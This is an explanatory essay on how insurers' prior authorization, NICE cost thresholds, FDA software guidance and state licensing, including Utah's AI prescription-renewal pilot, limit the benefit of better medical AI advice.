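# When payers and regulators, not AI capability, limit the benefits of medical AI advice

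## Who decides whether a recommended treatment is paid for and given?

Medical AI advice is a recommendation about diagnosis or treatment that software gives to a doctor or patient. Like a doctor's recommendation, it helps the patient only if someone agrees to pay for the care, the law allows the care and a licensed person acts on the recommendation. A gatekeeper is an institution whose consent is needed for any of these. Insurers, public programmes, regulators and licensing boards are all gatekeepers, and they were overriding doctors long before software gave medical advice. In the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, the first gatekeeper a patient encounters is usually the payer, meaning the insurer, employer or public programme that pays for care.

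### One request, from the hospital to the independent reviewer

Suppose a woman of 80 breaks a hip. Four days after surgeons repair it, the hospital doctor recommends a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists would get her walking again. Rehabilitation or nursing after a hospital stay is called post-acute care. At her age she almost certainly has Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. She is either in Original Medicare, where the government insures her directly, or in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays a private plan to provide her Medicare benefits. *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of eligible people have been in private plans since 2023.

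Medicare's page *Skilled nursing facility care* sets out the coverage rules. She must have spent at least three days in a row in hospital as an inpatient (time "under observation" does not count), she must enter the facility within about 30 days of leaving, and a doctor or other provider must have decided that she needs skilled nursing or therapy every day. Care that keeps her from getting worse qualifies, even if she is not expected to recover fully. In 2026, Original Medicare charges her a $1,736 deductible, which she will normally have already paid for the hospital stay, and nothing more for the first 20 days. She then pays $217 a day through day 100 and the full cost after that.

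If she has Original Medicare, the government's own programme, nobody reviews the request in advance. The facility admits her and sends Medicare the bill. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, Original Medicare requires advance review only for a short list of services, such as certain outpatient procedures, non-emergency ambulance trips and some medical equipment.

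A private plan will probably require prior authorization, which is a payer's review of a treatment request before the treatment is given. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that 95% of Medicare Advantage enrollees are in plans that require it for nursing-facility stays. Prior authorization is one form of utilization review, which covers any payer review of whether care was needed and is covered, whether it happens before, during or after treatment.

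The reviewer has to judge medical necessity, the standard in law or contract that care must meet before the payer covers it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, explained the standard for Medicare Advantage plans in a 2024 memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. A plan must apply Original Medicare's coverage criteria and consider the individual patient's history, her physician's recommendations and her clinical notes. It may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must publish them. Under the memo, in a case like the hip fracture, if the doctor orders a nursing facility and the patient meets the criteria for admission, the plan cannot refuse or send her somewhere cheaper instead. It can refuse only by finding that she does not meet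 the criteria, or on procedural grounds, such as the facility being outside the plan's network.

Hospital staff send the health plan a request for approval with the patient's notes. Since January 2026, plans have had seven calendar days to answer a standard request, down from 14, and they must answer urgent requests faster. A federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to review the case before the plan refuses a treatment as not medically necessary. The regulation does not require this review for approvals.

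Her doctor can often ask to speak to a doctor at the plan, which the industry calls peer-to-peer review. The rules vary by insurer. Wellcare's *Peer-to-peer review* allows the conversation after the notice of refusal, but not once anyone has filed an appeal. *Fighting Back Against Medicare Advantage SNF Denials*, from the hospital trade publication RACmonitor, describes plans' reviewers refusing nursing-facility stays because of how far the patient had walked, or because she needed no intravenous drugs. The second reason fits poorly with Medicare's own rules, under which a need for daily physical therapy can be enough. Only 16% of physicians in an American Medical Association (AMA) survey said their counterpart had suitable qualifications, according to Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026). The AMA represents the doctors whose requests are in dispute, so the figure is better evidence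 of their frustration than of the reviewers' competence.

If the plan doesn't change its position, it issues a denial, which is a payer's refusal to cover a request or claim. A denial can be partial, as when a plan approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

She can then appeal, and Medicare's guide *Appeals in Medicare health plans* describes five levels. She, her representative or her doctor has 65 days to ask the plan to reconsider. The plan must answer a request for care she has not yet had within 30 days, or within 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger her health or recovery. According to CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*, it must use the 72-hour limit whenever a physician asks. If the plan still refuses, it must automatically forward the case to an Independent Review Entity, which has the same time limits. The health department, HHS, explains that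 Medicare hires this reviewer, which has its own doctors. The remaining levels are an administrative law judge (for cases worth at least $200 in 2026), the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal court (at least $1,960).

For a patient in a hospital bed, the time each review takes matters more than the number of levels of review. Two fast reviews can take six days and two standard ones sixty, before any extension. Even after an approval, the plan can review her case again during the stay, which is called concurrent review, and stop paying. She can challenge that decision in a separate fast appeal, in which the plan must prove that stopping is right.

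### Who reviews, and who keeps what is saved

Original Medicare pays a separate fee for each service. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, notes that this gives providers a reason to deliver more services and more intensive ones. The nursing facility gains financially when the woman arrives. If a reviewer working for CMS denies a service, the government keeps the money.

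Medicare Advantage plans, by contrast, gain financially from covering less care. A plan receives a fixed monthly payment for each member, and in its March report MedPAC (2026) expected these payments to total an average of $16,242 per person in 2026. MedPAC says this gives plans "incentives to reduce unnecessary services", but fixed payments also give them an incentive to reduce necessary ones. Original Medicare paid an average of about $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay in 2023, so a single stay can cost roughly what a plan receives for that member in a year.

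Some of what a plan saves by refusing care stays with the company, and some can reach its other members through lower bids and larger rebates. Each plan bids for the cost of providing standard benefits, and a bid at or below a local benchmark becomes the plan's base payment (MedPAC, 2024). Plans that bid below the benchmark also receive a rebate, which they spend on lower charges, lower premiums and extra benefits. In January MedPAC (2026) put rebates at 15% of all payments to plans. Taxpayers don't save money, because Medicare pays plans more per person than it would spend on similar people in Original Medicare. Freed and colleagues, drawing on MedPAC, put the difference at 14%, or $76 billion in 2026.

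Most younger Americans with private insurance get it through work, but the company named on their insurance card may not be the one paying their claims. Center Forward (2025) distinguishes two arrangements. In a fully insured plan, the employer buys a policy from an insurance company, which designs the coverage and carries the risk. In a self-funded plan, the employer pays its workers' claims with its own money and usually hires an outside administrator to handle them. KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) found that 71% of covered workers were in self-funded plans. When the administrator turns down a request from one of these workers, the employer saves money. Among large firms, 10% had responded to forecasts of higher costs by adding requirements such as prior authorization.

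According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), federal law exempts private employers' self-funded plans from most state insurance rules, so a state's protections may not reach most workers. Federal law does require a "full and fair" review of every claim, and it lets people with private coverage request an external review by a body independent of the plan.

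Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes, also works mostly through private plans. In July 2024 they covered 78% of its members, according to KFF's *10 Things to Know About Medicaid Managed Care* (2026). The state pays a plan a fixed monthly sum per member, and the plan bears the risk that care will cost more. Broadly speaking, states must set that sum so that plans can be expected to spend at least 85% of it on care, and 33 states always require a plan to return money if it spends less than the state's minimum. These rules limit how much a plan can earn by refusing treatment.

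Federal inspectors reported in 2023 that Medicaid plans denied 12.5% of prior authorization requests, more than twice the Medicare Advantage rate at the time. Members have 60 days from the date on the denial notice to appeal, but KFF's *Prior Authorization Process Policies in Medicaid Managed Care* reports that mailed notices often arrived late or not at all. Outside review is through a state hearing. Review by independent doctors is available only in states that choose to offer it, according to KFF's *Medicaid Managed Care Reporting and Transparency*.

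### How often Medicare Advantage plans refuse

The most complete count of denials is for Medicare Advantage, because CMS requires the plans to report them. The plans made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, about 1.7 per member, according to KFF's latest analysis. They fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%), up from 6.4% in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the plans fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

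That last figure is the overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed, though people often misread it as the share of all denials that were wrong. Plans reversed about 380,000 of the roughly 470,000 denials that were appealed. Those reversals were roughly 9% of all denials, and about 3.6 million denials were never appealed. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case a smaller share of the rest were mistakes, but some patients may not appeal because they are too ill or tired. KFF adds that some first requests may have lacked the right documents, and that a plan may reverse a denial to avoid being overruled by the independent reviewer, which would hurt its Medicare quality rating. The figures don't show how many of the unappealed denials were errors. They also combine all types of service, which hides differences between them. For example, federal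 inspectors found that plans denied 12% of requests for nursing-facility stays.

Comparing insurers by denial rate alone can also mislead, because some handle more requests per member than others. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance handled three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Centene handled 2.9 requests per member and denied 12.3% of them, which comes to nearly 36 denials per 100 members.

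Comparisons with Original Medicare can mislead in the same way. It refused 22.9% of the requests it reviewed in fiscal 2024 (CMS calls these "non-affirmed"), but it reviewed only about 628,000, mostly for services it had chosen because of past overuse or because they are often cosmetic. That comes to less than one denial per 100 people, compared with about 12 per 100 in Medicare Advantage.

### Refusing to pay and refusing permission

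These decisions concern one patient's bill, but two other kinds of permission apply to everyone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products and decides whether a company may market a drug or device, and state licensing boards decide who may practise medicine.

A regulator's approval of a treatment does not guarantee that payers will cover it. The FDA has approved GLP-1 drugs for weight loss, but only 18% of firms with 200 or more workers cover them for that purpose in KFF's employer survey. Medicaid must cover nearly all approved drugs, but a statutory exception lets each state decide whether to cover weight-loss drugs. Sixteen states covered GLP-1s for obesity in October 2025, according to KFF's *A View of Medicaid Today and a Look Ahead*.

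A payer's refusal, unlike a regulator's, does not forbid treatment. The woman with the broken hip may still go to the nursing facility if she pays for it herself. But few people recovering from surgery can find about $16,000 at a few days' notice, with no certainty of getting it back on appeal, so for most patients the refusal works almost as a prohibition. In the AMA survey, 79% of physicians reported that patients abandon treatment over authorization problems, though this figure does not show how many patients do so.

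### England decides for the whole treatment

A health system can also decide once, for all patients, whether to pay for a treatment. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether a new medicine is worth its price to the National Health Service (NHS). It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine the length of life a treatment adds with its effect on quality of life. One QALY equals a year in full health. NICE divides the extra cost of the new medicine, compared with current treatment, by the extra QALYs it brings. A medicine that costs £12,000 more per patient and adds 0.4 of a QALY therefore has an extra cost of £30,000 per QALY.

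That figure used to be at the top of NICE's standard range, £20,000 to £30,000. Maple Health Group's *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* gives 1 April 2026 as the date the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000. The new range also applies to appraisals already under way. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a medicine below the range should be recommended, and one above it does not count as cost-effective. Within the range, the committee weighs factors such as uncertainty and novelty. In practice committees have some discretion even outside the range, and for ultra-rare diseases NICE can go to between £100,000 and £300,000. NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year, and expects the higher range to add three to five. Where to set the range is a political choice, which NICE says rightly belongs to the elected government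 in a tax-funded service.

American payers also make rules for whole classes of treatment, such as Medicare's national and local coverage criteria. But they then apply those rules patient by patient, and price is not among the factors a Medicare Advantage plan must consider when judging medical necessity. NICE considers price openly and decides in advance, so the patients who lose out from a refusal are a known group and the reason is published, but each has less to argue about individually. A clearer explanation of why a particular patient needs a treatment, whether a doctor or an AI wrote it, can persuade an American reviewer to approve it. It does little for an English patient whose medicine NICE has turned down, because NICE bases its decision on the price and on evidence about the whole group.

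## When does better AI advice fail to produce better care?

A recommendation helps a patient if it is right and the patient then gets the care. If *a* is the share of patients who receive the right recommendation, and *g* is the share of those patients who then get the recommended care, the share of all patients helped is *a* × *g*. Developers of medical AI work mostly on *a*. Gatekeepers affect *g*, as do more ordinary obstacles such as waiting lists and out-of-pocket costs.

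In this example, which uses invented figures throughout, 1,000 patients have a treatable condition. Doctors working alone recommend the right treatment to 800 of them, so *a* is 0.80. With a good AI system, they recommend it to 950, so *a* is 0.95. The table shows how many patients get the right treatment if 92% of those advised correctly can get it, and if only half can.

| | *g* = 0.92 | *g* = 0.50 |
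|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.80 (doctors alone) | 736 | 400 |
| *a* = 0.95 (doctors with AI) | 874 | 475 |
| Extra patients helped | 138 | 75 |

The same improvement in advice helps 138 more people in one setting and 75 more in the other. Where *g* is 0.50, even perfect advice would help only 500 of the 1,000.

Suppose someone can raise either factor by a small amount, *d*. Raising *a* adds *d* × *g* to the share of patients helped, and raising *g* adds *d* × *a*, so the same increase helps more patients when it goes to the lower factor. With *a* at 0.95 and *g* at 0.50, raising *a* by five percentage points would help 25 more patients per 1,000, while raising *g* by five points would help about 48 more. With *a* at 0.80 and *g* at 0.92, raising *a* would help 46 more and raising *g* would help 40 more. This arithmetic leaves out how expensive or difficult each improvement is. A hospital, for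 example, can buy better software but has little power over an insurer's coverage rules.

### Most requests succeed

For much medical care, *g* may already be high. The 0.92 in the example is roughly the approval rate in Medicare Advantage, where plans refused 7.7% of requests in 2024, and many treatments need no approval. Refusals are even rarer in some hospital departments. *Insurance Denials and Patient Treatment in a Large Academic Radiation Oncology Center* reports a denial rate of 1.3% in a department with more than 15,000 cases. A large centre may have more staff to contest refusals than a small clinic, and most insurers there waived authorization for patients under 18, but in a department like this one the payer would hardly limit the benefits of better advice.

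Many refusals are also temporary. *National perspectives of barriers by insurance and pharmacy benefit managers* followed children with inflammatory bowel disease whose insurers had delayed or denied a drug. Of these children, 77% eventually got approval for the drug or dose their doctors had first requested. The rate was 83% when the obstacle was prior authorization and 50% when it was something else, such as a rule that the child must try another drug first. In an older press release, the AMA's *Survey*, Jack Resneck Jr., then the AMA's chair-elect, conceded that "insurers eventually authorize most requests" but complained about the paperwork and delay beforehand.

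The model doesn't account for that complaint, because it counts late treatment as a success. A child who starts a drug after two months of painful flares adds as much to *g* as a child who starts it the same week. For a condition that gets worse quickly, *g* should count only the patients who get care in time to benefit, and approval rates don't measure that.

### Requests that nobody makes

Denial rates also miss the requests that doctors never submit. A doctor who expects a refusal or dreads the forms may prescribe something else. In *Prior Authorization of Medication and Its Influence on Provider Behavior*, Salzbrenner, Scheier and Qiu (2025) start from the observation that prescribers have changed what they prescribe to avoid prior authorization, and try to identify which groups of prescribers do so. *Barriers and promoters to adapting research findings to clinical care* reports interviews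 with clinicians who treat hereditary angioedema, a rare disease that causes attacks of swelling. Some of them were so frustrated with prior authorization that they avoided it and felt discouraged from prescribing the newest drugs. In some cases an insurer would authorize a drug only if the patient had already tried it, and the clinician had no samples to give.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that doctors request the right treatment for only 80% of the patients who should have it, and the payer approves 92% of those requests. The published denial rate is 8%, but *g* is 0.80 × 0.92, or about 0.74. The payer's statistics leave out most of the remaining quarter of patients because their doctors never made a request.

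The best measurement of this effect comes from Medicare Part D, the drug coverage that private insurers run for Medicare. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) studied people on low incomes, who pay almost nothing for covered drugs. If their plan closes or becomes too expensive for the government subsidy, Medicare moves them to a randomly chosen plan unless they pick one themselves, and 91% stayed in the plan Medicare chose. The plans differ in which drugs need authorization. In New York in 2009, six of the nine subsidised plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those six required authorization for it. The researchers could therefore use records from 2007 to 2015 to compare similar people, in the same region and year, who did or did not need authorization for the same drug.

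Brot and colleagues found that an authorization requirement cut the share of people using a drug by 26.9%. They had no data on individual requests, but their preferred estimate, from earlier studies, was that insurers reject about 4% of them. At that rate, refusals would account for only about three of the 27 percentage points, and the rest would come from requests that nobody made. They suggest that some patients learn at the pharmacy counter that the drug needs approval and never go back to the doctor. An industry survey they cite found that 83% of requests start only after the patient has run into the requirement.

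So a high approval rate is poor evidence that prior authorization has little effect. But the 26.9% doesn't measure lost good care, because some of those people may not have needed the drug, and about half of the lost use shifted to another drug of the same type.

Some doctors also give up after a refusal. In the AMA's latest survey, 67% of doctors asked about appeals said they did not expect to win, 55% said they lacked the staff or time, and 53% said the patient's care could not wait for the plan's approval, according to *Denials, delays and burdens keep growing* (2026) from the trade publisher Becker's.

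### When better advice means more expensive care

The model treats *a* and *g* as separate, but in practice a change in one can change the other. Insurers require authorization mainly for expensive drugs. For the most expensive 5% of branded drugs in the Part D study, plans that could require authorization did so 59% of the time. In 2015, drugs that required authorization made up 3.6% of filled prescriptions and 20% of drug spending after rebates. For cancer drugs, more than half of spending was on prescriptions that required authorization.

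An AI system that draws on the latest research will sometimes recommend a newer drug where a doctor would have chosen an older one. If, in the invented example, the system raises *a* from 0.80 to 0.95 but its recommendations cost more and *g* falls from 0.92 to 0.75, the number of patients who get the right treatment falls from 736 to 713. The gain from better advice disappears once *g* drops below about 0.77. The example overstates the loss, since a patient who can't get the new drug will often get the old one and benefit somewhat. It also assumes that better advice leads to more expensive treatment, but the right treatment may be a cheap generic, an exercise programme or stopping a drug, none of which is likely to need a payer's permission. Software that documents a case well could also raise *g* directly.

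Deterred requests could also affect the advice itself. If a system were trained on doctors' past prescriptions, those requests would be missing from its training data. It might then recommend the older drug because doctors had avoided the paperwork for the newer one. No insurer would have refused anything, and the problem would look like a weakness in the AI's medical knowledge.

### What review saves

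Refusals can also have benefits, though the discussion so far has counted them only as losses. Payers require review because some of the care doctors order does little for the patient or costs far more than an equally good alternative, and refusing it can save considerable money.

Brot and colleagues modelled how patients and doctors choose between drugs, then simulated a ban on prior authorization. The ban would have raised drug spending by about $96 per person a year, or 3.6%, and saved about $10 in paperwork. They assumed that each request costs doctors and insurers $22.48 in staff time. If each request had cost $200 and insurers had rejected 15% of them, the requirements would still have saved about as much as they cost. This holds only for the drugs that insurers had chosen to restrict, which tend to be expensive and have few users. Extending authorization to every drug would have cost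 more in paperwork than it saved.

It is much less clear whether the patients lost more than the payers gained. When the requirements prevented use of a drug, patients took another drug of the same type about half the time and no drug the other half. Patients with five or more chronic conditions usually switched (78.6% of the lost use), while those with none more often went without. Authorization had a smaller effect on types of drug with large known benefits, such as heart and diabetes drugs, which suggests that it is somewhat selective by medical value. It also reduced use more among older and non-white patients, which is harder to defend on medical grounds.

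The researchers estimated the value of the lost drugs from how much drug use rises when people join Medicare's low-income subsidy programme and their own costs fall to almost nothing. If authorization screens out the people who value a drug least, the lost drugs were worth about $56 per person a year, less than the net saving of $86. If it screens people out at random, they were worth about $207, more than twice what the system saved. The data don't show which is closer to the truth. The estimates of the effect on health are too imprecise to help, because they are compatible with both serious harm and real improvement.

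A second study found large savings with no sign of harm. People with kidney failure usually travel to a dialysis centre three times a week to have their blood cleaned. Medicare covers an ambulance only if no other transport is safe, but for years it paid before checking, if it checked at all, and some companies carried patients who didn't need an ambulance. Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million dialysis ambulance rides between 2003 and 2017. It began to require prior authorization in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina in December 2014, and added five more states and Washington, DC, in 2016. In *Ambulance Taxis*, Eliason, League and colleagues (2025) used this staggered start to compare places with the requirement to places that did not yet have it.

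Spending on the rides fell by 68% almost immediately and stayed down. Criminal prosecutions of ambulance companies had cut it by only about 19%, and civil lawsuits had no measurable effect. Patients kept going to dialysis, and Eliason and colleagues could rule out a drop of 0.6% or more in monthly sessions. They found no rise in deaths or hospital stays, even among people who had taken at least 100 ambulance rides before the change. Patients who still rode were sicker than earlier riders, as expected if the rule was working. The researchers estimate that the government would have saved $4.8 billion if the rule had started in 2003.

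Much of the effect here also came from deterrence, and in this case most of the deterred requests should not have been made. Medicare approved 35% of requests in the first year and between 57% and 66% in later years. Claim denials jumped at first and then declined, partly because companies stopped submitting claims that were likely to fail.

Ambulance rides were a favourable case for review because the reviewer had one fairly simple question to answer, many rides were plainly unnecessary, and most patients who lost the ambulance could travel some other way. The savings also went to the government rather than to a private plan with shareholders. Few of these features apply when a reviewer refuses a cancer drug or a nursing-facility stay.

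Better AI advice would also make review less valuable, because fewer requests would be bad. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, with *a* at 0.80, if doctors sent the payer all 1,000 recommendations, 800 would be right and 200 wrong. A reviewer who refused 8% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones would make 64 mistaken refusals and 100 correct ones, so most refusals would be justified. If AI raised *a* to 0.95, a reviewer applying the same standards would make 76 mistaken refusals and 25 correct ones, so about three in four refusals would be errors. If AI advice becomes much more reliable, payers will have less reason to review it, and reviewing it at the old rate would do more harm than good. A payer might reasonably ask for proof of the improvement before reducing review, especially if the system's developer profits when doctors order more care.

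### What delay costs

Doctors describe more harm than either study found. In a December 2025 AMA survey of 1,000 practising physicians, 95% said that prior authorization delays necessary care, and 26% said it had led to a serious adverse event, such as a hospital stay, permanent impairment or death. Sixty-one percent said it at least sometimes destabilises a patient whose condition had been under control (Henry, 2026, *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises*).

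Doctors are an interested party, and those surveyed handle an average of 40 requests a week, which take them and their staff 13 hours. The 26% is a share of doctors, not of patients or requests. At 40 a week, a doctor makes about 2,000 requests a year, and one case of serious harm among them would be enough for the doctor to answer yes. The survey is therefore good evidence that serious harm happens, but almost no evidence of how often. In the same survey, 32% of doctors said that insurers often or always deny their requests, which is hard to reconcile with the low denial rate in Medicare Advantage. Some specialties and insurers do have far higher rates, but people probably also remember denials better than approvals.

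The doctors dispute the savings as well. In the survey, 88% said prior authorization increases the overall use of health care, because patients start on treatments that don't work (75%), make extra office visits (73%) or end up in urgent or emergency care (47%). The Part D study can't rule this out, since its $96 figure covers only drugs, not hospital bills for untreated patients. The ambulance study found no increase in hospital stays, but few of those patients had lost anything they medically needed.

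The evidence suggests that review does the most good where unnecessary care is common and easy to recognise, and the most harm where delay is dangerous and the patient has no good substitute. An overall verdict on prior authorization would average over cases that have little in common, and so would a single value of *g*, which could be close to 1 for a course of radiotherapy and much lower for a new drug that doctors have stopped asking for.

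### Do institutions set the pace?

The argument about payers is one case of a broader claim about AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them made a similar case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

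Kapoor and colleagues' 2026 essay uses medicine as its example. Some people expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics answer that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials cause the delay, but criticise the sceptics for not asking whether drug testing itself could be faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. In terms of the model, they regard *g* as something people can change.

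Medicare tried the ambulance rule in three states in 2014, and spending fell sharply within months. The rule saved the government money and needed no new technology, and the researchers found no harm to patients. Yet it did not cover the whole country until August 2022, nearly eight years later, and the pandemic explains only the last part of the delay. If an institution can take that long to adopt a change that saves it money, better AI advice is unlikely to make it move quickly on one that costs it money.

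The case against the claim is that sufficiently capable AI would reduce delays and refusals by payers and regulators as well as improve doctors' decisions. Much of the delay comes from reading records, running trials and checking safety data, and AI could do a growing share of that work. More capable AI can also remove the reason for a refusal. Payers restrict expensive drugs, so they would be much more willing to cover an AI-designed drug that was cheap to make and kept people out of hospital than an expensive drug backed by a clever argument. And where no effective treatment exists, there is no right recommendation to make, so *a* is zero and insurance reform can't help. AI might dramatically improve what medicine can do for those diseases.

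*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that it underrates how much superintelligent AI could change. The two camps are closer on the near term than this suggests. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint piece about the essay and a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, Kapoor et al. (2025) treat AI as mostly an ordinary tool until "strong" artificial general intelligence arrives. The camps disagree about what happens after that.

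On existing, expensive treatments, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have the stronger argument. An insurer that refuses to cover an expensive drug usually has a financial reason, and a more accurate recommendation doesn't remove that reason. Their claim is weaker for treatments that nobody has invented yet. A cheap drug that restored failing kidneys would end the dispute over ambulance rides to dialysis without any change to Medicare's rules, though its maker would first have to convince the FDA that it worked.

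## How do regulators and licensing rules limit what medical AI may do?

An AI system that gives medical advice is a product that does part of a professional's job, so it may need permission from both the FDA, which regulates products, and the states, which license professionals, though some uses need permission from neither.

### When software counts as a medical device

Federal device law covers software meant to diagnose or treat disease, and its maker may need the FDA's permission before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised on 6 January and corrected slightly on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but it shows companies which products the agency intends to pursue.

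Software has to meet four conditions to be exempt:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a sensor or laboratory instrument, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
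- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Small differences in the data or its use can change how it is classified. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. A holiday photograph becomes a medical image once software analyzes it for a medical purpose. The table applies the conditions to three of the FDA's examples.

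| Tool | What it uses | What it produces | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic adviser | Symptoms, recent hospital stays, earlier antibiotics | One antibiotic for a doctor to consider | No enforcement, if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Skin lesion analyser | An image of the lesion and the skin around it | A finding of malignant or benign | Medical device |
| Sepsis alarm | The patient's medical record | An urgent alert to staff | Medical device |

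The skin tool is a device because it analyses an image. The sepsis alarm may use the same kind of records as the antibiotic adviser, but it is a device because sepsis can kill within hours, and the FDA reasons that staff responding to an alarm have no time to check the software's reasoning. The FDA expects time pressure to worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. For the same reason, it regulates software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble in the next 24 hours, though software that predicts longer-term risk can go unregulated.

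The law firm Cooley, which advises technology companies, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA supports its worry about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. That is thin support for a rule that decides which products need regulation, though the worry may still be justified.

Another of the FDA's examples matters more for large language models. It is a tool that uses a database of clinical studies to rank authorised depression treatments for a doctor. The tool analyses no images and isn't used for urgent decisions, but the FDA counts it as a device because the doctor can't read the full studies or see which of them best match the patient. A similar tool for cancer drugs that does show its studies can be exempt. A language model can cite studies too, but it may be hard to establish that it based its answer on them.

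The main change in 2026 is that software can avoid regulation even if it gives only one answer. The antibiotic adviser, for example, can now name one drug without adding worse ones. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool had to offer more than one option to avoid regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the earlier guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that the statute arguably did not contain.

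The FDA still holds that a tool giving one specific answer falls outside the exemption. It has only said that it does not intend to enforce the rules in such cases. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency made the changes without asking for public comment. A later commissioner could presumably reverse them just as quickly.

### Why a chatbot can advise but not prescribe

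Under the same guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. Yet anyone can describe a rash to a general chatbot and get a suggested diagnosis. The legal difference depends largely on intended use. The FDA doesn't treat an activity monitor as a medical device unless its maker specifically intends or markets it for a medical purpose, and the maker of a general chatbot can similarly argue that it sells a general-purpose tool for answering questions.

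In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that consumer AI tools were proliferating while no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The rules give companies a reason not to market a chatbot as a medical adviser, because doing so brings duties that a general-purpose competitor can avoid, even if patients ask both the same questions. The FDA has raised the possibility of stricter controls on patient-facing tools because patients are less able than doctors to spot a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

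State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* explains, so a pharmacist can't dispense a prescription drug on a chatbot's advice alone. Laboratories, specialists and payers also usually want an order from a licensed clinician for tests and referrals. Even if a chatbot correctly tells a woman that she needs a blood pressure drug, she still has to find a licensed professional who agrees to prescribe it.

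### Utah's experiment with prescription renewals

Utah has made the best-known exception. A state office can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. In January 2026 it made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose chatbot renews prescriptions. A patient asks for a renewal online and photographs the old prescription label. The system checks the request and can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days.

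Utah's program for AI prescription renewals is narrow in scope. The commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counted 192 eligible drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and the state has since removed one. A licensed professional must already have prescribed the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from starting a new drug, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled substances. Doctronic also excluded all injectable drugs.

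The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. The company must send monthly reports that include how often doctors agree with the system, and it may not sell patients' data. Injured patients keep their right to sue. Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

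Human review is meant to decrease in three phases. Doctors first check every request, then 10% of cases, and finally a random sample. In August, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI had therefore not yet renewed prescriptions without a doctor's review.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor then reviewed the request. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The system referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, who thought the referral was appropriate in 69% of those cases and overcautious in 31%.

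For every 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor would approve. It would also hold back about 87 requests that a doctor considered safe to renew. It erred more often on the side of caution, which the state said it welcomed in a new system. If doctors checked only a tenth of cases, about 20 of the 22 doubtful renewals would go through without a doctor's review.

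Those 20 patients would not necessarily come to harm. In an earlier status report, the state said that the disagreements it had seen carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The test was also generous, because a renewal counted as sound if either of two doctors approved it. Doctors who can see the AI's recommendation may also lean towards it. The figures lack a comparison with ordinary practice, where busy doctors also renew prescriptions they should have questioned. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

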